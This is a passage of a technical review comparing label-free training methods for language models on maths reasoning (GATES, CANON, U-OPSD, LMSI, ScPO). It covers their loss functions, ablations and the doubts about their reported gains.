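Suppose five of the eight teacher rollouts answer 12, two answer 14 and one reaches the length limit. The question passes the agreement test. If one of the five contains the phrase "according to the passage", the student trains on the other four. The student never sees the document, so imitating that phrase would teach it to cite evidence it does not have.

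Let $g_i$ be 1 if question $i$ passes the test and 0 otherwise, and let $e_{ij}$ be 1 if teacher rollout $j$ survives the third step. Write $y^T_{ij}$ for that rollout, $q_i$ for the question and $d_i$ for the document. The off-policy loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} = -\frac{1}{M_T}\sum_{i,j} g_i\, e_{ij} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^T_{ijt} \mid q_i,\, y^T_{ij,<t}\big),$$

where $M_T$ is the total number of tokens in the surviving rollouts. The document is absent from this formula. It influenced what the teacher wrote, but the student has to predict the teacher's text from the question alone. Discarding minority rollouts adds a second difference between teacher and student, which would exist even without a document.

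The on-policy loss uses student rollouts $y^S_{ij}$ that end in a readable answer, marked by $v_{ij} = 1$. For each token, the model compares its log-probability with and without the document:

$$A_{ijt} = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\log \pi_\theta\big(y^S_{ijt} \mid d_i, q_i, y^S_{ij,<t}\big) - \log \pi_\theta\big(y^S_{ijt} \mid q_i, y^S_{ij,<t}\big),\,-5,\,5\Big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = -\frac{1}{M_S}\sum_{i,j} g_i\, v_{ij} \sum_t A_{ijt}\, \log \pi_\theta\big(y^S_{ijt} \mid q_i, y^S_{ij,<t}\big).$$

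$M_S$ is the number of student tokens included, and training treats $A$ as a constant. If the document makes a token more likely, $A$ is positive and the student learns to write that token more often. Without the clipping, the average gradient would be that of the reverse KL. The limits of ±5, a probability ratio of about 148 in either direction, stop a few extreme tokens from dominating an update.

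The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{off}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} + 0.02\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}},$$

where the last term is a KL penalty that keeps the student close to the original model.

### Results

Stein and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, for one epoch (about 17 updates) on 551 questions written by a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They kept only questions for which at least five of eight teacher rollouts agreed on the answer, and they held out another 50 for testing. On those 50, the student's accuracy without documents rose from 46.0% (23 correct) to 62.0% (31 correct), measured against the larger model's consensus.

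They also tested the student on four sets of mathematics problems that come without documents. The table gives maj@8.

| Training | MATH | AMC | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 9.6 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 20.2 |
| GATES | 65.6 | 26.5 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| Imitation of all teacher rollouts | 60.8 | 24.1 | 19.5 | 24.7 | 32.3 |
| Reward for the majority answer | 44.0 | 10.8 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 21.3 |
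| Final answers only | 35.6 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 7.7 | 16.2 |
| Final answers only, document in prompt | 35.8 | 10.8 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

Training on final answers alone reduced accuracy on the held-out questions to 12% in one version and 10% in the other, probably because the model learned to answer without reasoning first. The reward left the reasoning intact but hardly improved the average. Only training on the teacher's full reasoning produced large gains.

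Imitating every teacher rollout, with no agreement test, accounted for 12.1 points of GATES's 15.2-point gain. When the model gave a single answer by always choosing the most probable token, GATES scored 40.0% and plain imitation scored 40.3%. GATES's advantage in this experiment came more from consistent answers than from a more accurate best guess.

It is harder to tell how much the document contributed. Stein and colleagues observe that the trained student more often writes structured solutions that end in a readable answer. A model without instruction tuning could learn to do that from its own tidier rollouts. None of their comparisons trains on a teacher without the document, and such training produced much of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

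### Which losses mattered

Stein and colleagues also varied the loss weights and added a third loss, which rewards teacher rollouts for giving the majority answer. All the runs below used the agreement test.

| Off-policy weight | On-policy weight | Reward weight | Benchmark average | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 35.4 | 62 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 35.7 | 54 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 32.2 | – |
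| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30.6 | 48 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 28.6 | – |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 33.2 | 52 |

The second and third rows differ only in the on-policy weight, and raising it lowered benchmark performance by 3.5 points. Adding the on-policy loss to training with only the reward, as in the fifth row, lowered it by 4.6 points. Stein and colleagues say on-policy training adds a modest benefit when the agreement test is in place, but they list no run that keeps the off-policy loss and drops the on-policy one, so this can't be checked from the table. Removing the agreement test from the first configuration lowered its held-out accuracy to 54%.

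*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (Cho, Jeon and Choo, 2026) offers a reason why on-policy training does badly when the teacher's advantage is access to a document. If the document contains the code ABCD and the student begins with X, all later feedback is on text that begins with X. The student gets no practice at continuing from A until it has learned to write A. Reverse KL adds a second obstacle. Its gradient for a token is proportional to the student's probability for that token, so it does little to raise the probability of the tokens the student most needs to learn, to which the student gives low probability. In its experiments on questions about research papers, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.148 without the paper and 0.764 with it, where 1 is a perfect match. Off-policy distillation raised the score without the paper to 0.442, and on-policy distillation with reverse KL raised it to 0.390.

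On-policy training may catch up if it continues long enough. Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, used forward KL for both kinds of training on Wikipedia articles about recent disasters. Off-policy training reached 78% accuracy with about a fifth as many training tokens, but on-policy training ended higher. They found that the student's text soon drifts into generalities, where the document adds little. On chemistry questions, the difference between teacher and student was 17 times smaller beyond the 512th token than at the fifth to eighth tokens. The GATES setup favoured off-policy training because it had about 17 updates and an on-policy loss based on reverse KL.

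### The "oracle" loss

The third loss is confusing because Stein and colleagues call it both a consensus reward and an oracle correctness reward. The second name suggests that it relies on known correct answers. The formula in their appendix shows otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} g_i L_{ij}}\sum_{i,j} g_i\, r_{ij} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta\big(y^T_{ijt} \mid d_i, q_i, y^T_{ij,<t}\big),$$

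where $L_{ij}$ is the length of the teacher rollout and $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the rollout gives the teacher's majority answer. No outside answer enters into it. The oracle that does come from outside, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, serves only to score the held-out questions.

Two of their explanations contradict this formula. They suggest that the loss may strengthen correct rollouts on questions with little agreement, but $g_i$ is zero for those questions. They also suggest that the loss can correct a confidently wrong majority, but the formula rewards every rollout that gives the wrong majority answer.

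The "Oracle Only" run, which used the reward and the KL penalty but no distillation, averaged 33.2% on the benchmarks. The "Outcome RL" baseline averaged 21.3%, although it is described almost identically, as using a reward based on teacher consensus plus a KL penalty. The two may apply the reward to different rollouts or treat unreadable answers differently, but Stein and colleagues do not explain the 11.9-point gap. If the formula describes the "Oracle Only" run correctly, training the model with the document in its prompt was enough to produce most of the benchmark gain. That would be another reason to doubt that the gain depends on transferring the document's content to the student. GATES itself gives this loss a weight of zero, so its main results do not depend on what explains the gap.

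The same uncertainty affects a preliminary experiment in which the model wrote new questions during training. With its usual loss weights, GATES averaged 29.8% on the benchmarks, compared with 35.4% when trained on the fixed questions. The best variant added the third loss and reached 38.3%. All variants beat the 21.6% of SPICE, a self-play method that also generates questions from documents. Stein and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar questions more often lead the teacher to agree on a wrong answer, and that the added loss corrects such cases. A reward for agreement could not correct them, which leaves the improvement unexplained.

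### Documents that help and answers within reach

The method needs documents that make the teacher more accurate. In GATES, the teacher got 70.1% of the training questions right with the document, compared with 35.8% for the student without it. Irrelevant text did not help in an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, who cut off failed rollouts by Qwen3-1.7B partway and let the model continue. The model reached the correct answer in 77% of cases with the gold solution in its prompt, 37% with no extra text, and 32% with a solution to an unrelated problem.

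Having the teacher answer a small labelled sample with and without the documents would show whether they help. The size of the difference between teacher and student can't replace this check. In their diagnosis of on-policy self-distillation, Li and colleagues found that added context can widen the difference without making the training signal more useful. High agreement among the teacher's eight rollouts is also insufficient, because they all read the same document and can repeat the same mistake in it.

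The student must also be able to reach the answer without the document. It can do this for a question about how to solve an equation, but not for one about a figure that appears only in one company's accounts. After training to imitate all the teacher's rollouts, the model answered 74% of the held-out questions correctly with the document but only 54% without it. Stein and colleagues think it had learned reasoning that works only when the model can go back to the document and fix a faulty step. After training with GATES, the model answered 68% correctly with the document and 62% without it.

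GATES credits the agreement test with removing reasoning that copies from the document, but the test cannot detect copying directly, because eight teacher rollouts that copy the same figure from a page will agree. The student's rollouts offer a more direct check, and GATES already draws eight of them for every question. If none reaches the teacher's majority answer, the student may be unable to answer the question without the document.

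Many unlabelled questions come with no useful document. For these, Gkountouras and colleagues use a solution the model wrote itself in place of a document.

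## Training on a teacher that can read the agreed solution

Each rollout that reached the majority answer contains a full line of reasoning. CANON (July 2026) and U-OPSD (August 2026) put one of these rollouts in the teacher's prompt, where GATES puts a document. The teacher then scores the student's own rollouts token by token. The model can write such a solution unaided, but including it in the prompt gives the teacher the outcome of the vote, which the student lacks when it writes a single rollout.

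### One token position

Suppose the question is how many of 20 sweets are left after someone eats 2 a day for 4 days. Five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 14 and one hits the length limit. Consider one of the rollouts that answer 14, at the point where its text ends in "20 minus". The teacher is given the same unfinished text, but its prompt also contains a rollout that subtracted 8. The probabilities below are invented. The last two columns give the gradient of each divergence with respect to the student's logits.

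| Next token | Student | Teacher | Forward KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.400 | −0.090 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.400 | +0.095 |
| Anything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.005 |

The forward-KL column is the student's probability minus the teacher's. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with $m = (p+q)/2$ as the average of the student's distribution $p$ and the teacher's $q$, the gradient for token $v$ is

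$$\frac{p_v}{2}\left(\ln\frac{p_v}{m_v} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m)\right).$$

If one training step subtracted these amounts from the logits, the student's probability of writing 8 would rise from 0.30 to 0.47 under forward KL and to 0.34 under Jensen–Shannon. Once the student has written 6, the student and teacher are both likely to put most of their probability on an equals sign, so that position adds almost nothing to the loss. The teacher therefore has the most influence at the point where the calculation went wrong. If the correct answer were 14, the same step would make the student less likely to reach it.

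### How CANON trains

CANON samples 32 rollouts per question and finds the majority answer. From the set $\mathcal{S}_x$ of rollouts that give this answer to question $x$, it picks the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the untrained model $\pi_0$:

$$s_x = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{S}_x} \frac{\log \pi_0(y \mid x)}{|y|}.$$

This picks the rollout the model was most confident in, which may not have the soundest reasoning. In the original self-consistency experiments, models assigned nearly the same probabilities to correct and incorrect rollouts.

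The teacher is a frozen copy of the untrained model. Its prompt contains the question and $s_x$, introduces $s_x$ as a correct solution, although nobody has checked it, and asks for a new step-by-step solution guided by it. The teacher then scores all 32 rollouts, including those that already agree with the majority. With $M$ questions and $N$ rollouts for each, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|y^{(i)}|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\Big(\pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid x, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)\,\Big\|\,\pi_0\big(\cdot \mid x, s_x, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big)\Big).$$

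Dividing by each rollout's length gives long and short rollouts equal weight. CANON skips a question only if none of its rollouts has a readable answer.

Training makes one pass over the rollouts. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The 83 AMC problems yield 2,656 rollouts and about 13 updates, and the whole process, including sampling, takes 1.2 GPU-hours.

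### Gains across seven models

Gkountouras and colleagues first trained and tested on the same questions, which they call the transductive setting. This setting suits a trainer with a fixed batch of questions to answer, but it does not show whether the model would improve on new ones. The table gives the change in pass@1, in points.

| Model | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
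| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | +10.5 | +12.1 | +5.7 | +10.7 | +1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.6 | +6.5 | +2.9 | +8.1 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | +8.1 | +6.0 | +7.2 | +9.2 | +5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +4.9 | +6.2 | +3.1 | +9.0 | +3.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +4.7 | +4.3 | +1.6 | +1.7 | +5.5 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | +2.4 | +3.1 | +0.1 | +7.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | +8.4 | +15.4 | +3.0 | +8.2 | +5.8 |

Accuracy rose in 34 of the 35 cases. Testing four model families matters because reinforcement learning can improve Qwen models on mathematics even with random rewards. Gains were less consistent outside the Qwen family. LFM2.5's accuracy fell on MATH500, and its GPQA score before training was 23.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain on GPQA may come from giving readable answers more often.

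The AIME figures are the least certain because each set has only 30 problems. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on AIME 2024, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 19.8 points. Three repeat runs ended at 42.6%, 46.0% and 46.2%, compared with the reported 44.6%. On AMC, three training runs all ended within a point of the reported 76.5%.

The student might also gain simply by learning to finish within the length limit, since every consensus solution does. When Gkountouras and colleagues lowered the limit at test time from 4,608 to 3,072 tokens, CANON's advantage on AMC grew slightly, from 10.5 to 11.9 points. They did not test a much higher limit, which would show how much of the advantage remains when the untrained model has enough tokens to finish.

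### A gold solution in place of the agreed one

To measure what the teacher loses by relying on the vote, Gkountouras and colleagues ran CANON with verified solutions in the teacher's prompt. For each question, they sampled up to 512 rollouts until one matched the gold label. Unsolved questions kept their consensus solution. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 after training on the 83 AMC problems. The model had not trained on the other three sets.

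| Training on AMC | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 32.5 | 30.1 | 43.9 | 0 |
| CANON | 76.5 | 39.5 | 32.6 | 48.9 | 1.2 |
| CANON with gold solutions | 76.9 | 40.4 | 31.6 | 49.9 | 1.2 |
| GRPO with gold labels, 60 steps | 71.7 | 38.4 | 31.8 | 45.4 | 6.4 |
| GRPO with gold labels, 180 steps | 79.6 | 39.7 | 30.4 | 47.6 | 19.2 |

The hours for the gold-solution version exclude the time spent finding verified solutions. That version's 0.4-point lead on AMC is well within the margin of error. GRPO took 16 times as long as CANON and scored 3.1 points higher on AMC, but that lead is not statistically significant either. GRPO also had no clear advantage on the new questions.

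The near-tie on AMC is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two teachers were given different final answers on only about six of the 83 problems. The untrained model's majority answer was right on about 69, and the search found verified solutions for 75. On GPQA, the majority was right on about 123 of 198 questions and the search found verified solutions for 179, so the answers differed on more than a quarter of the set. When Gkountouras and colleagues trained on the GPQA questions themselves, gold solutions led consensus solutions by 62.5% to 54.6%, with a confidence interval for the difference of 4.7 to 11.2 points. On AIME 2024, gold solutions led by 48.0% to 44.6%, which could be chance. A consensus solution can replace a gold one where the majority is usually right, but it becomes a worse substitute as wrong majorities become more common.

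Even on GPQA, the student may have learned less from gold solutions than the lead suggests. With hundreds of attempts at a four-option question, some rollouts will pick the right letter by luck, so a verified solution can contain faulty reasoning. The student was also tested on the same questions it trained on, so it could have raised its score by learning only the letter.

A larger experiment used 339 mathematics questions for training and AIME 2024 for testing, with no problems shared between the two sets. CANON scored 41.7%, the gold-solution version 42.4%, and GRPO with gold labels 39.0%. These scores are too close to rank because the test has only 30 problems.

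### What the teacher needs to see

The next comparison changes only the text in CANON's teacher prompt. It includes a teacher with no useful context, a control that the GATES experiments lack.

| In the teacher's prompt | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 66.0 | 43.9 |
| Placeholder without content | 66.6 | 44.8 |
| Majority answer only | 69.5 | 47.2 |
| Consensus solution to another question | 69.9 | 47.7 |
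| Consensus solution to this question | 76.5 | 54.6 |
| Gold-verified solution | 76.9 | 62.5 |

The placeholder run shows that the training procedure has almost no effect by itself. Showing the teacher only the majority answer gives about a third of CANON's gain, and so does showing it a solution to a different question. An unrelated solution cannot help the teacher with the mathematics, so the student presumably learns something about form, such as how to lay out and finish a solution. Any general habit of finishing on time should also appear in the run with unrelated solutions, which gained only 3.9 points on AMC. The remaining 6.6 points of CANON's gain depend on reasoning about the question itself.

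The student also has to learn from its own text. When Gkountouras and colleagues fine-tuned the model to imitate the chosen consensus solution instead, AMC accuracy reached only 67.4%. In GATES, imitating the teacher's text produced most of the gain, but that teacher had written its text with the help of a document. CANON's consensus solution is the rollout to which the model already gave the highest probability, so copying it changes little.

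Rollouts that disagree with the majority also contribute. Without them, CANON reached 73.0% on AMC instead of 76.5%. Most of its gain therefore came from rollouts that already ended in the majority answer, which suggests that the teacher does more than correct wrong answers. This is relevant to U-OPSD, which leaves the agreeing rollouts out of the loss.

### How U-OPSD trains

U-OPSD keeps the procedure of OPSD, by Zhao and colleagues, but replaces the gold solution with one of the model's own. It samples eight rollouts per question, each up to 4,096 tokens long, and skips the question unless at least four of them give the majority answer. One agreeing rollout, $y^+$, goes into the prompt of a frozen teacher. The loss covers only a set $\mathcal{B}$ of rollouts that gave a different answer:

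$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|}\sum_{y \in \mathcal{B}}\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\pi_0\big(\cdot \mid x, y^+, y_{<t}\big)\,\Big\|\,\pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}\big)\Big).$$

This is the forward KL. As in OPSD, a cap limits how much any single vocabulary entry can add to it.

In the sweets example, the five rollouts that answer 12 pass the half-vote test. One of them becomes the teacher's reference, and the student can train on the two that answer 14. The loss excludes the truncated rollout, because an unfinished calculation is not evidence that the model would have reached a wrong answer. If all eight answers agree, there is nothing to train on, so the method trains mostly on questions where the model usually, but not always, reaches the same answer.

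Li and colleagues trained for 150 updates on questions from a set of 30,000 mathematics problems, then tested on five competition benchmarks outside the training set. Their length limit was much higher than in the CANON experiments, so truncation had less influence.

### U-OPSD against training with gold labels

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B can answer in two modes. In thinking mode, they write a long exploratory chain of reasoning before the answer, and in non-thinking mode they start on the solution directly. The table gives average accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 (another school competition), MATH500 and AMC 2023.

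| Model and mode | Untrained | GRPO, gold labels | OPSD, gold solutions | U-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 40.96 | 45.86 | 46.29 | 49.49 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 43.57 | 45.43 | 52.04 | 54.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 74.85 | 76.35 | 76.20 | 77.05 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 76.09 | 76.92 | 77.97 | 77.99 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 67.00 | – | 67.10 | 68.78 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 75.77 | – | 76.33 | 77.46 |

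In non-thinking mode, U-OPSD gained 8.5 and 10.7 points and beat both methods that used gold labels. In thinking mode, it gained about 2 points, and the 8B model's lead over OPSD was 0.02 points. The models already scored close to the maximum on two of the five benchmarks in that mode, which left less room for improvement.

U-OPSD's lead over OPSD may come from its choice of questions and rollouts, since it would be odd if a solution that is sometimes wrong taught more than a correct one. OPSD draws one rollout of up to 1,024 tokens for each question, while U-OPSD draws eight longer ones and keeps only questions on which their answers differ. Li and colleagues did not run U-OPSD with a gold solution in the teacher's prompt and everything else unchanged. Gkountouras and colleagues made that comparison with CANON, and the gold solution was at least as good on the questions used for training.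 Style may also contribute to U-OPSD's lead, because a solution in the model's own words may shift the teacher's probabilities more on mathematical steps and less on phrasing.

According to the model cards for the released models, the four u-OPSD runs used different settings. These runs trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, each with and without thinking.

| Run | Required vote share | Rollout shown to the teacher | Cap per entry | Update reported |
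|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, non-thinking | 0.5 | Random agreeing | 0.000001 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | 0.5 | An agreeing one | Not listed | 150 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.5 | Longest agreeing | 0.05 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 0.3 | Shortest agreeing | 0.06 | 75 |

The 4B thinking run also trained on unanimous questions, using the shortest rollout as the student's text and showing the longest to the teacher. According to the cards for both thinking runs, the student and teacher were both in thinking mode during training, but the paper describes a thinking teacher and a non-thinking student.

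The way Li and colleagues chose checkpoints weakens the claim that U-OPSD needs no labels. They saved six checkpoints per run and reported the best, and the model card for the 4B non-thinking model confirms that they chose step 50 using the evaluation benchmarks. Someone without gold labels could not choose a checkpoint this way. OPSD and GRPO had the same advantage, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gains.

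All the scores come from single runs. According to the u-OPSD card, repeated tests of the untrained 4B model differed by up to about 2.6 points on the five-benchmark average. The gains over the untrained models in non-thinking mode are far larger than that, but the leads over OPSD are close to that size, at 3.2 points for the 4B model and 2.3 for the 8B. The card also lists OPSD at 43.14 for the 4B model, compared with 46.29 in the paper, which shows how much the baseline can vary between runs.

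### Why Qwen3-8B has two scores

Li and colleagues report 54.31 for Qwen3-8B in their main results but 57.10 for the default version in their ablations, which change one setting at a time. They do not explain the difference, but it may come from the setups described in the u-OPSD card. The run that scored 54.31 trained on one randomly chosen disagreeing rollout per question and was scored at the final checkpoint. The ablations trained on the longest disagreeing rollout and used the best checkpoint.

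Another of their experiments gives a rough estimate of the first change's effect. Training on the longest disagreeing rollout averaged 58.02 over several choices of reference, compared with 56.03 for a random one. That difference would account for about 2 of the 2.8 points, and the rest could come from the choice of checkpoint or ordinary variation. It is unclear why the same experiment gives 59.00 rather than 57.10 when both the reference and the training rollout are the longest available, but the 57.10 may come from a run with a different reference.

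54.31 is the fairer figure to compare with OPSD's 52.04, which the card gives at the same training step. The 57.10 figure is useful only as the baseline for the other ablations.

### Which agreed solution to show

Neither method seems to depend much on which agreeing rollout the teacher sees. Li and colleagues tried the longest, the shortest and a random one, each combined with three ways of choosing the disagreeing rollout. Seven of the nine combinations ended within 2.1 points of the best. Gkountouras and colleagues did not compare their most confident rollout with other choices, but they tried using three consensus solutions at once, averaging the log-probabilities of three teachers. AMC accuracy fell slightly, from 76.5% to 75.6%.

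Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Own Solutions* that this kind of training has a deeper problem. They study a setting where a program can verify answers, and they show the teacher one of the model's own correct rollouts. If a question has several correct rollouts and the teacher sees a different one each time, forward KL pulls the student towards an average that may not correspond to any workable solution. In their experiments on Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, five ways of distilling from such a teacher all did worse than GRPO alone.

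This is hard to reconcile with U-OPSD's 10.7-point gain on the same model, but the five variants added distillation to the GRPO objective, so two signals competed, whereas CANON and U-OPSD train on distillation alone. CANON also fixes one consensus solution per question, so its student never has several teachers for the same text. On a new question, the student still has no information about which solution a teacher would have been given, so some averaging is unavoidable. Averaging may be harmless where two solution methods diverge, because a student that gives each opening a probability of one half can sample either and continue with it.

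### Jensen–Shannon or forward KL

CANON and U-OPSD give conflicting evidence on three design choices, most sharply on the choice of divergence. CANON gained 10.5 points on AMC with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. In U-OPSD, Qwen3-8B scored 43.34 with the same divergence, just below the untrained model's 43.57, and 57.10 with forward KL.

Forward KL worked both in U-OPSD and for Gkountouras and colleagues. The latter chose Jensen–Shannon using a separate set of development questions, but forward KL did better on AMC itself, at 78.2%. It is unclear why Jensen–Shannon failed in U-OPSD. Wrong pseudo-labels are not the cause, because Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with gold solutions. Their Qwen3-1.7B model started at 36.7% on AIME 2025 and, after 50 updates, scored 43.9% with forward KL, 37.5% with reverse KL and 36.9% with Jensen–Shannon.

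The cap on each vocabulary entry's contribution to the loss could explain the failure. OPSD and U-OPSD both use one, but CANON's published loss does not. An entry's contribution to the Jensen–Shannon divergence is never negative. In the sweets example, the tokens 8 and 6 contribute 0.041 and 0.052. A cap of 0.000001 would replace both values with the same constant, which has no gradient, so the student would learn nothing at that position. Under forward KL, the tokens contribute 0.593 and −0.220, and the negative contribution still affects the weights because it is below the cap.

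This account is incomplete. The surviving forward-KL term keeps shrinking as the student gives more probability to 6, so minimizing it pushes the student in the wrong direction. A cap that tight should therefore do harm if the code applies it exactly as Zhao and colleagues describe. The model card for the 8B run lists no value for the cap. Repeating the Jensen–Shannon run without a cap would be a simple test.

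The gradients also suggest that Jensen–Shannon does little to introduce steps that the student almost never takes. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it 0.5, with all remaining probability on one other token, the gradient with respect to the token's logit is −0.49 for forward KL and about −0.017 for Jensen–Shannon. This could matter more in U-OPSD than in CANON, because U-OPSD trains only on rollouts that did not reach the agreed answer. But CANON also trained on such rollouts and benefited from them, and nobody has tried CANON's loss on those rollouts alone.

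Reverse KL failed in U-OPSD. The average output grew from 2,700 characters at step 25 to 99,000 by step 125, and the share of outputs with a readable answer fell from 99% to 33%. Comparing only the probabilities of the token the student had written also gave no gain, with a score of 43.45. Restricting forward KL to the teacher's 100 most likely tokens scored 59.01, at least as good as using the full vocabulary, and requires less computation.

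### A bare answer

CANON gained 3.5 points on AMC when the teacher received only the majority answer. In U-OPSD, removing the reasoning from the reference lowered scores by 10.3 to 15.8 points, and all three versions with only the answer in the reference scored below the untrained model.

The choice of rollouts may explain this. In CANON's AMC experiment, about two thirds of the rollouts already ended in the majority answer. A teacher given the answer 12 can confirm a calculation that is leading to 12. In U-OPSD, every training rollout ends in an answer other than the majority one. If a calculation is leading to 14, a teacher given only "12" has no worked steps to draw on, and it may favour jumping early to the answer. Training on final answers alone did similar damage in the GATES experiments.

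U-OPSD also trained for up to 150 updates, compared with about 13 for CANON on AMC, so a bad signal had more time to harm the model. Separating these explanations would require running CANON with a bare answer and only the disagreeing rollouts, or U-OPSD with a bare answer and all rollouts.

### A frozen or a moving teacher

A live teacher shares the student's weights at every update, so it could improve along with the student. When Gkountouras and colleagues tried one on 390 mathematics questions, accuracy fell to zero, compared with 72.1% for the frozen teacher. Within five updates, the loss was exactly zero and every rollout ran to the length limit without an answer. The loss measures only whether the teacher's and student's predictions match, and because the two share weights, their predictions can match perfectly even when the text is meaningless.

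Li and colleagues tried something milder. Their teacher was an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student, which after each update keeps a fraction $\beta$ of its old weights and takes the rest from the student:

$$\bar{\theta}_n = \beta\,\bar{\theta}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_n.$$

With $\beta = 0.995$, the best score was 2.4 points higher than with the frozen teacher, and the score at step 150 was 4.1 points higher. This result conflicts less with CANON's than it appears to, because the teacher lags far behind the student and cannot follow a sudden change. After 150 updates, the starting weights still make up almost half of the teacher ($0.995^{150} \approx 0.47$).

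The comparison by Jin and colleagues also favours slow updates, though their teacher sees gold demonstrations. Raising $\beta$ from 0.50 to 0.99 increased accuracy on school science questions from 80.4% to 82.6%. CANON also updates its teacher slowly, by starting a second round with new rollouts and a new frozen copy of the trained model as the teacher. On AMC, accuracy rose to 77.4% in the second round and fell to 76.4% in the third. After training on the 339 mixed questions, a second round lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.7% to 38.8%. Each new teacher came with new rollouts and a new consensus, so these runs do not isolate the effect of updating the teacher.

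No published run uses an EMA teacher in CANON or a fully live one in U-OPSD. GATES trains with a live teacher without collapsing, but most of its loss comes from imitating selected text and only a small part from matching distributions. A frozen teacher is the safer default for someone training without labels, because they would have no accuracy scores for choosing $\beta$.

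## Using the vote as a filter, a preference or a reward

In CANON and U-OPSD, a teacher scores every token of a rollout. Earlier methods use the vote more simply. They train the model to imitate the rollouts that agree with the vote, train it to prefer those rollouts to the others, or reward agreement in reinforcement learning. These methods use less of the information in the rollouts. Imitation ignores the rollouts that disagree, and preference training uses only one of them per question. Reinforcement learning uses all of them but reduces each to a single number.

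### Fine-tuning on the rollouts that agree

Wang and colleagues ended their paper on self-consistency by suggesting that voting could produce training data, so that a model would later need only one rollout. Huang and colleagues did this later in the same year when they fine-tuned PaLM on its majority rollouts, a method they called LMSI ("language model self-improved"). With $r_i$ equal to 1 for a rollout that gives the majority answer and 0 for any other, it minimises

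$$-\sum_i r_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Self-training raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K with one answer per question from 56.5% to 73.5%, nearly matching the 74.4% that the original model reached with a vote. Much of the gain depended on including the reasoning in the training examples. Huang and colleagues turned each rollout into four examples, two with the reasoning and two with only the final answer. When they trained on only the examples without reasoning, accuracy reached 61.6%.

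They also trained one model on questions from six datasets and tested it on six others. Accuracy rose on all six test datasets, by 8 to 10 points on two that closely resemble part of the training data and by only 1 to 4 points on the rest. UL2, a much weaker model, gained little even on the datasets it trained on. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 5.4% to 6.1%.

With LMSI, the model learns nothing useful from a question on which all eight rollouts agree. It trains on all eight, so the vote filters nothing out and the updates cancel on average. When the rollouts disagree, the minority answers become less likely only because the majority answer becomes more likely.

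### Preferring one rollout to another

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, lower the probability of a minority answer directly. Their method, ScPO, picks a random rollout $y^+$ with the most common answer and a random rollout $y^-$ with the least common one. It weights the pair by the difference in votes,

$$w = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k},$$

where $V$ counts the rollouts that share an answer and $k$ is the number sampled. If five of eight rollouts answer 12 and two answer 14, the pair has a weight of 3/8. The loss is

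$$-w \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right) - \frac{\alpha w}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x).$$

The first term is direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model at the start of the round. The term falls as the preferred rollout gains probability relative to the rejected one, and its gradient shrinks once the gap between them is large. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred rollout, as in LMSI. A question with a unanimous vote has a weight of zero.

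Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds on Llama-3 8B, with eight rollouts per mathematics question and sixteen per question in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The model also wrote extra training problems. The table gives accuracy after the second round, when the model chooses the most probable token at each step.

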